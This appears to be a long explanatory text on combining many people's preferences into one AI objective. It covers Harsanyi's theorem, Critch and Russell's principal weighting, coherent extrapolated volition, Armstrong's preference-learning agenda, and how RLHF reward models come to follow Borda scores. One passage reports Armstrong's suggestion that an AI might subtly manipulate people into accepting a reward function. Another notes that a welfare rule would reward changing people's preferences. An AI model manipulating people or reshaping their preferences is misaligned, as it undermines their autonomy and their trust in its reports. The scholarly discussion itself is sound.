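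### Utility and well-being

Harsanyi believed his theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and that nothing in it connects these with well-being.

The woman in the earlier example is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam as the alternative. Bangkok may give her three quarters of the extra well-being over Amsterdam that Cardiff would. Or it may give her only half, and she insists on a 3/4 chance because she dislikes risk. She would make the same choices either way. In the second case, her utilities overstate the first gains in well-being and understate later ones. Adding up such utilities is a form of prioritarianism, a rival of utilitarianism that gives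 extra weight to gains for the badly off.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen thought only the mathematics was worth keeping, which he called "primarily a representation theorem". On his view, it shows how to describe certain rankings with numbers, but gives no reason to think that the numbers measure anything morally important. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) says the objection rests on the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is really ordinal. If a person's utilities are all positive, squaring each lottery's expected utility preserves her ranking of the lotteries, though taking the expectation of the squared utilities may not. Weymark concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but he doesn't accept that it saves Harsanyi's argument.

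Greaves defends Harsanyi and calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer precisely to any one quantity. People could say that Bangkok was better for the woman than Amsterdam, but there was no fact about whether its value to her was half or three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. In her view, Harsanyi proposed a precise meaning for a vague word rather than confusing utility with something else. He then showed that the utilitarian formula is true under that meaning.

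Someone who accepts Harsanyi's three premises has to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, whether or not Sen and Weymark are right. But if they are right, a machine that maximises this sum may not make people as well off as possible, even with the right weights.

### Setting the weights

A person's weight has no meaning until the scale of her utilities is fixed. Her utilities are equally correct if we double them, and if we also halve her weight, the weighted sum stays the same. "Give everyone equal weight" is therefore an incomplete instruction, because equal weights can rank the options differently when the units change. To complete it, someone has to say when a difference in one person's utility is as large as a difference in another's. People's choices do not reveal this, as the holiday example showed.

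Harsanyi had a second argument, which seems to supply equal weights. In it, an impartial observer ranks outcomes for a society she will join, with an equal chance of being any member. If she maximises expected utility, she ranks the outcomes by the average of everyone's utilities. But to choose between A and B, she must already be able to compare utilities between people, so that she can judge whether it's worse to be one of the 51 who get B or one of the 49 who get A. The philosopher John Rawls argued that she would instead make the worst position as good as possible and ignore the average.

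Another approach is to calculate a scale for each person from her own utilities. Scaling by range sets her worst option to 0 and her best to 1. Scaling by variance shifts and rescales her utilities so that their mean over the options is 0 and their variance is 1. Both methods give everyone's preferences the same overall size, measured by range or by variance. The table shows the results of both methods for Case II.

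| Method | Weight of each of the 49, relative to each of the 51 | Average for A | Average for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 1 | 0.951 | 0.541 | A |
| Range | 10 | 0.51 | 0.541 | B |
| Variance | 11.0 | 0.118 | 0.298 | B |

Rescaling the 49 people's utilities to run from 0 to 1 changes them from 0.9, 1 and 0.95 to 0, 1 and 0.5. Their mild preference for B now counts as much as anyone's strongest feelings, so a different option wins.

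The two methods can disagree. If the 51 gave B a utility of 0.02 instead of 0.1, B would win only if each of the 49 counted for more than 10.2 times as much as each of the 51. Scaling by range still gives a ratio of 10, so A wins, while scaling by variance gives 11.4, so B wins. The range depends only on a person's best and worst options, but the variance depends on all of them. The 49 put C exactly halfway between their extremes, which makes their variance small for their range, so scaling by variance gives them more weight than scaling by range does.

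The objection that both methods give too much influence to people who hardly care depends on our assumption that the raw utilities are on one scale. Designers who knew only each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities could not tell that the 49 hardly cared. Scaling doesn't show them who has more at stake, but it gives them a convention to use instead, which they can defend as fair in roughly the way that one vote per person is fair.

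A second problem is that the result depends on which options are listed. Adding a fourth option, D, that everyone rates at 0 changes the winner in Case II under both methods, even though nobody would choose D. Everyone's utilities then already run from 0 to 1, so scaling by range leaves them unchanged, and A wins again with 0.951. Scaling by variance also switches back to A. Both methods therefore violate Arrow's independence condition. Scaling by variance is also sensitive to near-copies, because listing a second version of an option that someone loves changes the variance of her utilities, though not their range. A complete reward function would require listing every possible outcome. Each person's range would then depend on the best and worst things that could ever happen, about which her behaviour provides almost no evidence.

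### People with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem implicitly assumes that everyone agrees about probabilities. People who disagree can all prefer, given their own beliefs, a policy that no fixed weights on their utilities would produce. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

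If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. But a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after it has seen the cake cannot follow this policy. Whatever the colour, it gives everything to Alice if her share of the total weight is above two thirds, gives everything to Bob if her share is below one third, and splits the cake if her share is between the two. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but at least one person would still expect no more than 20.

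Critch and Russell call the people the machine serves its principals. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, when each judges by her own beliefs. They prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, the machine always chooses the action that maximises the sum, over all principals j, of

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far) × Eⱼ(Uⱼ).

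Here wⱼ is the principal's starting weight, and Pⱼ is the probability her initial beliefs gave to the machine's observations, given its actions. Eⱼ(Uⱼ) is the utility she would now expect from the action. The proof uses the same geometry as Harsanyi's theorem. Because the machine can choose between policies at random, the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex shape, and every point on its outer edge maximises some weighted sum of the two.

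If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has nine tenths of the total, so she gets the cake. If they had the same beliefs, the probabilities would cancel and the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The machine in effect settles bets between its principals by giving more influence over its goals to those who predict its observations well. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, admits that this is a little counterintuitive. Someone with mistaken beliefs about the economy could lose influence over how the machine treats animals. But if the principals insisted on fixed weights, they would reject a policy that all of them prefer.

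It is less clear that Alice and Bob should want that policy. Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet gives one of them a utility of 30 and the other 0, while splitting the cake gives a total of 40. They agree on the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the colour. Greaves cites the view that people have the final say over their tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. Pitis thinks a policy of this kind is bad for society when the machine is better informed than its principals, and suggests trying to reconcile their beliefs instead. If the machine used its own probabilities for everyone, the weights would be fixed again, but it would sometimes do things that all its principals expect to be bad for them.

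The result also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen something that Alice had not, she would want to learn from him before she bet against him. Critch hopes eventually to help rival nations share one powerful system instead of racing to build separate ones, and he lists what the result still lacks for that purpose. Pareto optimality does not determine the starting weights, and even a policy that serves one nation and ignores the other counts as Pareto optimal. Each side may also gain by misstating its beliefs or exaggerating how well it would do without an agreement.

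### People with different discount rates

People also differ in how much they care about the future compared with the present. Pitis shows that this difference alone can make the sum of individually consistent preferences inconsistent. In his example, one agent combines two objectives, work and play, but the objectives could equally belong to two people. Each day the agent either works or plays. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so play tomorrow counts half as much as play today. Work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9.

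| Plan | Total value on day one |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it postpones work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

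Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose that each person meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and is dynamically consistent, which means that what she prefers today for tomorrow is what she will prefer tomorrow. Suppose also that the aggregate's rewards depend only on the current situation and action. Then, for some combinations of discount factors, no aggregate can meet the same conditions, give everyone's preferences some influence, and be indifferent whenever everyone is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the aggregate has to be a weighted sum of people's utilities. To stay consistent from one step to the next, the sum must have the same discount factor as each person, which is impossible if two people have different ones.

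This problem goes away if the aggregate reward depends on history. After every step, the machine multiplies each person's weight by her own discount factor. In the example, the weights on the second day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working every day from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while one more day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the machine keeps to its plan. It needs to store only one extra number per person, but the reward for the same action in the same situation now depends on how much time has passed. A fixed table of outcomes and numbers could represent this reward only if the description of each outcome included the history.

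The solution gives patient people more and more power. After ten steps, the weight on work has grown by a factor of about 357 relative to the weight on play. The solution also binds everyone to the preferences people had on the first day. Pitis considers this a strong argument against using it over long periods, since later generations should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. He proposes a compromise in which the influence of earlier weights gradually fades. In a version of the example where the agent slowly comes to value occasional play, under one setting of this rule the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.200. Someone must still choose how fast the earlier weights fade, because the preferences do not determine it. Pitis also leaves open how to set the aggregate's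 own discount factor, which he calls a normative question.

Kulkarni and Neth study groups whose preferences change in response to the machine's actions. They add up everyone's utilities at each moment and maximise the discounted total over time. A machine following this rule will sometimes reject an option that everyone currently prefers in favour of one that leads to higher utilities later. Kulkarni and Neth conclude that unanimity at a given moment is not a compelling requirement for a policy that maximises long-run welfare. However, their rule would also reward a machine for changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

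## Proposals for a fully specified human objective

The aggregation theorems assume that each person's utilities are already known. Real people's preferences change, conflict and often rest on mistakes, so anyone specifying a complete human objective must first decide which version of each person's preferences to use. The main proposals differ most on this choice.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

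In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes consulting the people we would become if we were wiser. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so handing Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

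Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to everyone alive. The AI starts with a model of each person's mind, perhaps even a complete readout of her brain, and with its own knowledge of the world. It then estimates what she would want after four changes:

- She knows more, as Fred would if someone opened the boxes.
- She thinks faster, and so finds better ways to get what she wants.
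- She is more the person she wishes she were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to outgrow hatred and would later be horrified by the murder, the murder is not part of his volition.
- She has grown up further in the company of other people, so the estimate includes how they would influence one another.

Ideally, one would upgrade each mind, let it reflect for years and then ask for its opinion. The AI can only approximate this, and it predicts a range of opinions because people could develop in several ways. Yudkowsky describes the result with three rough quantities. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is today.

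The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people agree strongly and clearly and few strongly disagree. This differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%. The AI also needs much less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific outcome. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we cannot understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

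In the running example, everyone prefers B to C, so the AI could safely rule out C. Choosing between A and B is harder, because the AI would have to compare how strongly the two groups feel, and Yudkowsky gives no formula for that. Where people's wishes do not cohere, he wants the AI to leave their options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, notes that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. Unlike a complete reward function, CEV therefore does not have to rank every possible outcome.

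Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) may not produce a reward function. Yudkowsky calls it an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what procedure humanity would want instead. The result might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky wrote that the collective volition might change its own procedure or choose to write something other than a friendly AI.

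According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. His own claim was narrower: he called the essay obsolete because he had confused a procedure for asking what humanity wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in, but he added that the text was still not far from the mark. He now thought that the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the pleasant world and might have no place in the starting procedure, because a procedure that always requires compromise is very hard to replace with a better one. The method of combining what different people want therefore remains one of the least settled parts of the proposal.

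### Objections to CEV

People's wishes might not cohere even after extrapolation. Yudkowsky replies that many disagreements rest on factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and that extrapolation would reduce all of these. He also expects hatreds to cancel out, because they have different targets, while goodwill towards everyone adds up. If people's wishes still do not cohere, the designers may try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, but they must not force an answer. Too many attempts would be dangerous because, as Arbital explains, a version that passed after a dozen tries would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

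A more troubling possibility is that people's wishes cohere around something terrible. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of humanity turn out to be selfish. They might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, or they might exclude the other 20% from the process. He accepts that his design allows this. When a reader asked why he would not protect certain rights in advance, he answered that this would replace humanity's judgement with the programmers'. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also considers what advice he would give to terrorists who were building such a system and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them not to build in their own values, so he follows the same advice.

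He does allow an off switch. A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But if the ancient Greeks had built a CEV, their judge might have rejected a good future because it contained no glorious deaths in battle. The later account replaces the judge's present opinions with extrapolated ones:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition.
2. It separately extrapolates the volition of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. They can accept or reject the first result but cannot edit it.
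3. If they reject it, the AI repeats the first step without those parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote again. If they reject this result too, the AI shuts down.

The argument is that people whose selfish side is removed in the third step cannot fairly complain, because that side would have done the same to others. But the veto protects only the contributors' values, so a minority that did not contribute could still suffer an outcome it finds monstrous.

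Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", one method the later account uses to merge people's values. In this model, delegates with different values bargain, and each can spend most of its limited influence on the issues it cares about most, so a few strongly committed vegans could protect animals from a largely indifferent majority. But in Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the bargaining fails, each of the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this was reason enough to reject the random dictator as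 a starting point. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

There is also a dispute about who should count. One commenter listed four rival schemes: equal weight for every living person, equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and weight in proportion to present influence. The commenter pointed out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which makes them seem a poor way to prevent a fight over AI. The later account defends "everyone now alive" as a simple boundary on which people could agree. It adds that animals and the dead cannot withdraw their support, and that the living can still choose to protect them. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out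 animals, but it does not explain why powerful people would accept an equal share.

Yudkowsky no longer considers CEV a sensible goal for a first advanced AI. The goal is recursive, and even terms like "know more" involve value judgements, so an AI would probably first have to learn what its designers mean by them. He thinks the first system should perform some limited task that removes the immediate danger. Rival groups could agree in advance to try CEV later.

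### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, whose theorem with Mindermann shows that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's preferences, would consult people as they are now. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he argued against pursuing reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's preferences agree with her preferences about what to prefer. The easiest way to reach it is to have very simple preferences, or to be indifferent to everything. If many different minds end up in the same equilibrium, he said, the process has removed much of what made them different.

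In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong aims to construct a utility function for one person at one time. He wants an adequate function that preserves as much as possible of what the person cares about and avoids disasters, and he does not think there is a true one to discover. He warns that a search for elegance could sacrifice real preferences. People do not have utility functions, but Armstrong expects those who can alter their own minds to move towards having them, because inconsistent preferences waste value. He would rather build a stable function deliberately than let preferences drift until they become stable.

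The basic ingredient is the partial preference. It compares two situations within a person's own mental model, differing in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Such models are part of how the brain works internally, so the theorem about behaviour does not apply to them. Calling them preferences is still a normative assumption, as Armstrong acknowledges. The procedure has five steps:

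1. Find the partial preferences that the person has or would have if someone asked her a short question, and estimate how strong they are. The questions must be short because long questioning can create new preferences.
2. Work out what the symbols in her mental models refer to in the world.
3. Group similar preferences and extend them to all possible situations. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft.
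4. Put the preferences on a common scale and add them up.
5. Adjust the weights to reflect her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. Some meta-preferences concern the procedure itself, such as a wish for simple values.

Armstrong expects the sum to produce sensible compromises. An altruist with murderous urges, for example, might do charity work and play violent online games.

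### The sorting robot

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong tries the procedure on a robot that sorts "rubes" (red cubes) and "bleggs" (blue eggs) from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot cares more about rubes than about bleggs.

| What the robot prefers | Strength for a rube | Strength for a blegg |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin to wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Right bin to floor | 5 | 2 |
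| Floor to wrong bin | 4 | 1 |

These strengths are inconsistent. For a rube, the gap between the right bin and the wrong one is 12 when the robot compares them directly, but 5 + 4 = 9 when it compares each with the floor. We can set the floor to 0 and choose the utilities that minimise the sum of the squared errors. A rube is then worth 6 in the right bin and −5 in the wrong one, a gap of 11. A blegg is worth 4 in the right bin and −3 in the wrong one.

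Suppose the robot has a meta-preference that rubes and bleggs should count equally. If this meta-preference has a weight of 0.75, every strength in the table moves by 0.75 towards the average for its row. Rubes are then worth 5.5 in the right bin and −4.5 in the wrong one, and bleggs are worth 4.5 and −3.5. If the weight is 1.5 or more, both are worth 5 and −4.

The conveyor belt reveals a weakness in the method. The robot dislikes each step that an object moves along the belt, with a strength of 1. It also prefers a rube on the floor to a rube on the belt, with a strength of 2. Its preferences about bleggs are three points weaker, so it has no such preference about them. Nothing links the value of a blegg on the belt to its value elsewhere, so the procedure by default gives both categories the same average value. If the belt has four positions, a blegg is worth 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 as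 it moves along them. A blegg at the start of the belt is therefore worth more than one on the floor, which makes no sense. Armstrong removes the problem with a second meta-preference, that only the bins should matter. The weight of this meta-preference only has to exceed the strengths of the preferences about the belt, even if those preferences produce larger utilities. A robot without it would keep the strange values.

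Some preferences concern the robot's own role. If a second robot works in the same room, the first may expect not to care which of them does the sorting, but then want to keep up with the other once they start. A strong meta-preference for relying on its later views would let the procedure correct this mistaken expectation. The correction is a small extrapolation, and Armstrong's method includes it only because the robot would want it.

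If a purple cube then arrives, the robot could ignore it, treat it as partly a rube, or put it in one of the spare bins between the other two. The robot's existing preferences do not determine which is right, so the answer depends on the learning algorithm, the designers' defaults or further meta-preferences. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that underdefined values are a harder problem than contradictory ones. He takes this as a reason to avoid futures in which our moral categories break down.

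One reader of Armstrong's agenda objected that nobody could extend a preference for "positive conscious experience" to every possible universe without knowing which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should be able to extend preferences, but he conceded that it could not do this and assigned the problem to the second step, which deals with what mental symbols refer to. Another reader pointed out that if people have no true preferences apart from a chosen model of them, an AI has nothing to check its answer against. Armstrong replied that the AI should look for a good approximation that covers people's contradictions and uncertainties. He argues that even a poor approximation would avoid most disasters, because a clever AI would recognise any outcome that is obviously incompatible with what people want. This argument assumes that the ideal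 procedure is right and that the AI is trying to approximate it.

People may also reject any account of their values that a machine presents to them. Armstrong suggested involving them in constructing the reward function and perhaps, if it seemed safe, letting the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. Armstrong estimated at least a 10% chance that his route to safe AI was possible and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

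### Preferences about other people's lives

The agenda only covers how to construct one person's utility function, and if that person is cruel, the function will reflect it. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers how to merge different people's functions. The obvious method is to weight each function by some measure of its intensity and maximise the sum. But many preferences are about how other people live, such as wanting them to share one's religion or to have basic rights, so a simple sum may give a majority too much power over everyone else.

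He considers two remedies. One is to remove all preferences about other people, but this would also remove most preferences about society and culture. The other is to remove only anti-altruistic preferences, such as a wish for others to suffer. People could still want punishment as a deterrent or as redress for a victim, but not for the sake of abstract justice.

In Case II of the running example, this choice can change whether A or B wins. Suppose A would impose the customs of the 51 people on everyone, and those 51 prefer A to B only because of how the other 49 would live. If we remove this preference, the 51 people's utility for A falls from 1 to 0.1, the same as for B. The average for A drops from 0.951 to 0.492, while B stays at 0.541, so B wins. The result would be the same if the 51 wanted to protect the other 49 from abuse. Under the second remedy, A would lose only if the 51 wanted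 the others to be worse off.

Armstrong admits that the line is hard to draw, because wanting higher status for oneself is difficult to separate from wanting lower status for others. He suspects that people would agree to the second remedy if they negotiated, because they often care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's. He gives no evidence for this, and the claim is least plausible for people with strong religious or political convictions.

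### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku, who has a background in philosophy and programming, tried to express the whole problem in code. MetaEthical.AI, which Ku released in 2019, is a program for a hypothetical computer with unlimited processing power. It takes as input a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Ku wanted to solve the philosophical problems precisely enough that only engineering problems would remain.

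For each brain, the program first looks for a decision algorithm, a formal description of how the brain turns beliefs and values into choices. The algorithm must match the brain's causal structure and describe its behaviour briefly. It must also be charitable, meaning it attributes to the person as much coherence and rationality as the other requirements allow. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that requiring a short description is not enough by itself, so the causal match and charity have to exclude the wrong answers. Charity is a normative assumption.

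The program next has to determine what the brain's states are about. Ku starts with sense data, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds other concepts from them through logical and causal relations. The concept of an apple, for instance, might refer to whatever causes a certain pattern of sensations.

The program then looks for higher-order utility functions, which contain a person's standards for deciding what to value and how to decide. It uses them to calculate her rational utility function, the one she would arrive at if she followed those standards better. It simulates many ways she might develop and combines the resulting values, giving more weight to those that meet her standards and less to those that changed for unrelated reasons, such as noise or bias. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of becoming the people we wish we were, but Ku specifies the calculation.

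Finally, the program merges everyone's rational preferences into one ranking of outcomes. A reader asked how a ranking alone could help an AI choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that this was a problem and said the program would have to use preferences over lotteries. Even then, the program would lack a common scale for comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

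The same reader noticed that the compromise depends on how finely the program divides the world into outcomes. A common way to measure the distance between two rankings is to count the pairs they order differently. By this measure, the distance between the two groups in the running example is two, because they disagree about A and B and about A and C. If we divide C into two nearly identical outcomes, the distance becomes three, although nobody's opinion has changed. Ku replied that the first version assumed that the right division was given.

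Another reader doubted that distortions can be separated from genuine values, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered that each person's own higher-order standards decide this, and that no single set of norms has to apply to all minds. This answer works only if people have higher-order standards definite enough to decide hard cases.

Another critic predicted that the code would contain functions nobody knew how to compute, such as the one that maps a brain to the values of its rational self. Ku replied that only Kolmogorov complexity was uncomputable, and that a finite approximation could replace it. Automated tests covered about 42% of the procedures, mostly the simpler ones. But being computable in principle is a low standard, because the program may still need more computing power than anyone will ever have. It is mainly useful as a precise statement of the theory,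 which lets critics find faults like the missing lotteries.

### A simulated citizens' assembly

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measure the preferences of an existing language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and train it towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A real assembly is a group of ordinary citizens, chosen by lot to represent the population, who deliberate on a disputed question.

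To measure a model's preferences, they describe two states of the world and ask it to pick one. They repeat each question with the options in the opposite order and record how often the model picks each. They then fit a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

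where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

The researchers applied this method to 23 language models and 500 outcomes. Larger models had more coherent preferences, and for the largest the chance of a preference cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. Some of the preferences were disturbing. In GPT-4o's, for example, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues argue that training a model to give acceptable answers leaves such preferences in place, and that developers should change the utilities themselves.

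The paper uses a simulated citizens' assembly as the target because real assemblies are meant to reduce bias and polarisation. Its procedure draws citizen profiles from US census data, collects the simulated citizens' preferences, and rewrites the model's utilities to match them. It reports that this reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training data.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models have values and do not only repeat opinions from their training data, because random repetition would not produce such coherent preferences. They also found that linear functions of a model's internal activity could predict its utilities, more accurately in larger models. But the largest models chose their highest-utility option in only a little over 60% of open-ended questions, so the measured utilities explain only part of what they do. GPT-4o may also deny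 valuing some nationalities above others when asked directly. Calling its forced choices its real values and the denial a mistake requires a normative assumption, as it does for people.

The experiment suggests that developers can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target, but it does not show that the target is the right one. Simulated citizens have only the preferences that the simulation gives them, and they cannot object to the result. Even a perfect simulation would represent only the United States. The target also depends on how the citizens' preferences are combined. If each citizen picks one of two options and the target is the share who pick each, the target ignores how strongly citizens feel. Both cases of the running example then come out as 51% for A over B.

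## How reward models combine the judgements of many people

Chatbot developers use RLHF, which is much simpler than any of these proposals and fits one reward model to everyone's choices. The fitting procedure applies a voting rule, even though nobody has to choose one.

### From choices to scores

To turn annotators' choices between pairs of responses into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper. If r(y) is the score of response y, the probability that an annotator prefers y to z is

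P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so we can set any one score to zero.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty, called the logistic loss:

log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

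If the two scores differ by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator picked the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when she picked the other. In practice r is a neural network, often a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number.

The formula has one function r for all annotators. The model treats their disagreements as noise around the same true scores, so a 51–49 split means that two responses are almost equally good. The running example contradicts this assumption. Since 51% prefer A to B and 51% prefer A to C, the model would score A 0.04 above each. B and C would then have equal scores, and people should split evenly between them, but all 100 people prefer B. Training still finds the scores that fit these preferences best, even though no scores fit them exactly.

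### How much annotators disagree

Early datasets provide little evidence about whether disagreement between annotators is noise. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, and PRISM, a more diverse dataset from 2024, has 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 annotators. Both had only one annotator per prompt, so nobody can check whether two people would have chosen differently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) used the language model GPT-3.5 to relabel part of HH-RLHF. Its labels matched the original annotators' 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators about as often. This is indirect evidence that people's preferences differ, but carelessness and close calls could also produce such low agreement.

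In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked directly for differences in values by surveying 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses. For most prompts, two responses expressed opposite values (secular against traditional, or self-expression against economic and physical security), one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer. The researchers averaged each person's choices along both dimensions. In every country most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four quadrants.

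Some of this spread must be due to chance, because each person made only about 14 choices that were relevant to the two dimensions. The researchers wrote the responses to bring out differences in values, so the survey doesn't measure how often people disagree about ordinary pairs of chatbot answers.

Ordinary pairs may hide disagreement. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers were almost all secular and in favour of self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the range the models covered. When a model produced four responses to a prompt, none was traditional in 60–80% of cases, and the same was true of responses that stressed security. Annotators can't show that they would have preferred a kind of response they weren't offered.

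As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model for four responses that represent diverse values. This raised the share of prompts with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. Models fine-tuned on such data learned whichever values the labels favoured. They beat the original models about 70–90% of the time, while models fine-tuned on ordinary data did so about half the time. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the test shows what models can learn from such data, rather than what people want. The researchers then used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts.

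### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda score

We can work out how the fit resolves disagreements if we assume that annotators compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, that there is enough data to know exactly what share of people prefer each response in a pair, and that each response can have any score.

1. Raise the score of one response, y, very slightly. For each rival z, the average loss changes in proportion to the predicted share of people who prefer y to z, minus the actual share.
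2. At the best fit, no small change reduces the loss, so these differences add up to zero. The total of y's predicted win shares therefore equals the total of its actual win shares.
3. Add half a win to both totals, as if y had tied with itself. Every response now faces the same list of opponents, so its predicted total depends only on its own score, and rises with it.
4. A response with a larger actual total must therefore have a higher score.

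A response's Borda score is its actual total divided by the number of its rivals, which equals the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative. The fitted scores therefore rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this ranking result for RLHF. Developers often add a small penalty for large scores, which doesn't change the order.

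The table applies this to the running example.

| Response | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.51 |
| C | 0.49 | 0 | – | 0.49 | 0 |

B wins even though a majority prefers A to every other option, including B. With these scores, the model predicts that 33% of people prefer A to B and 69% prefer A to C. Both predictions are wrong, but their sum, 102%, is correct.

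The next stage of training can widen the gap. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(k·r) and rescales the results so they add up to 1, where k sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the chatbot was originally equally likely to give A, B or C, then at k = 1 it would give B 58% of the time and A 29%. At k = 5 it would give B 97% of the time.

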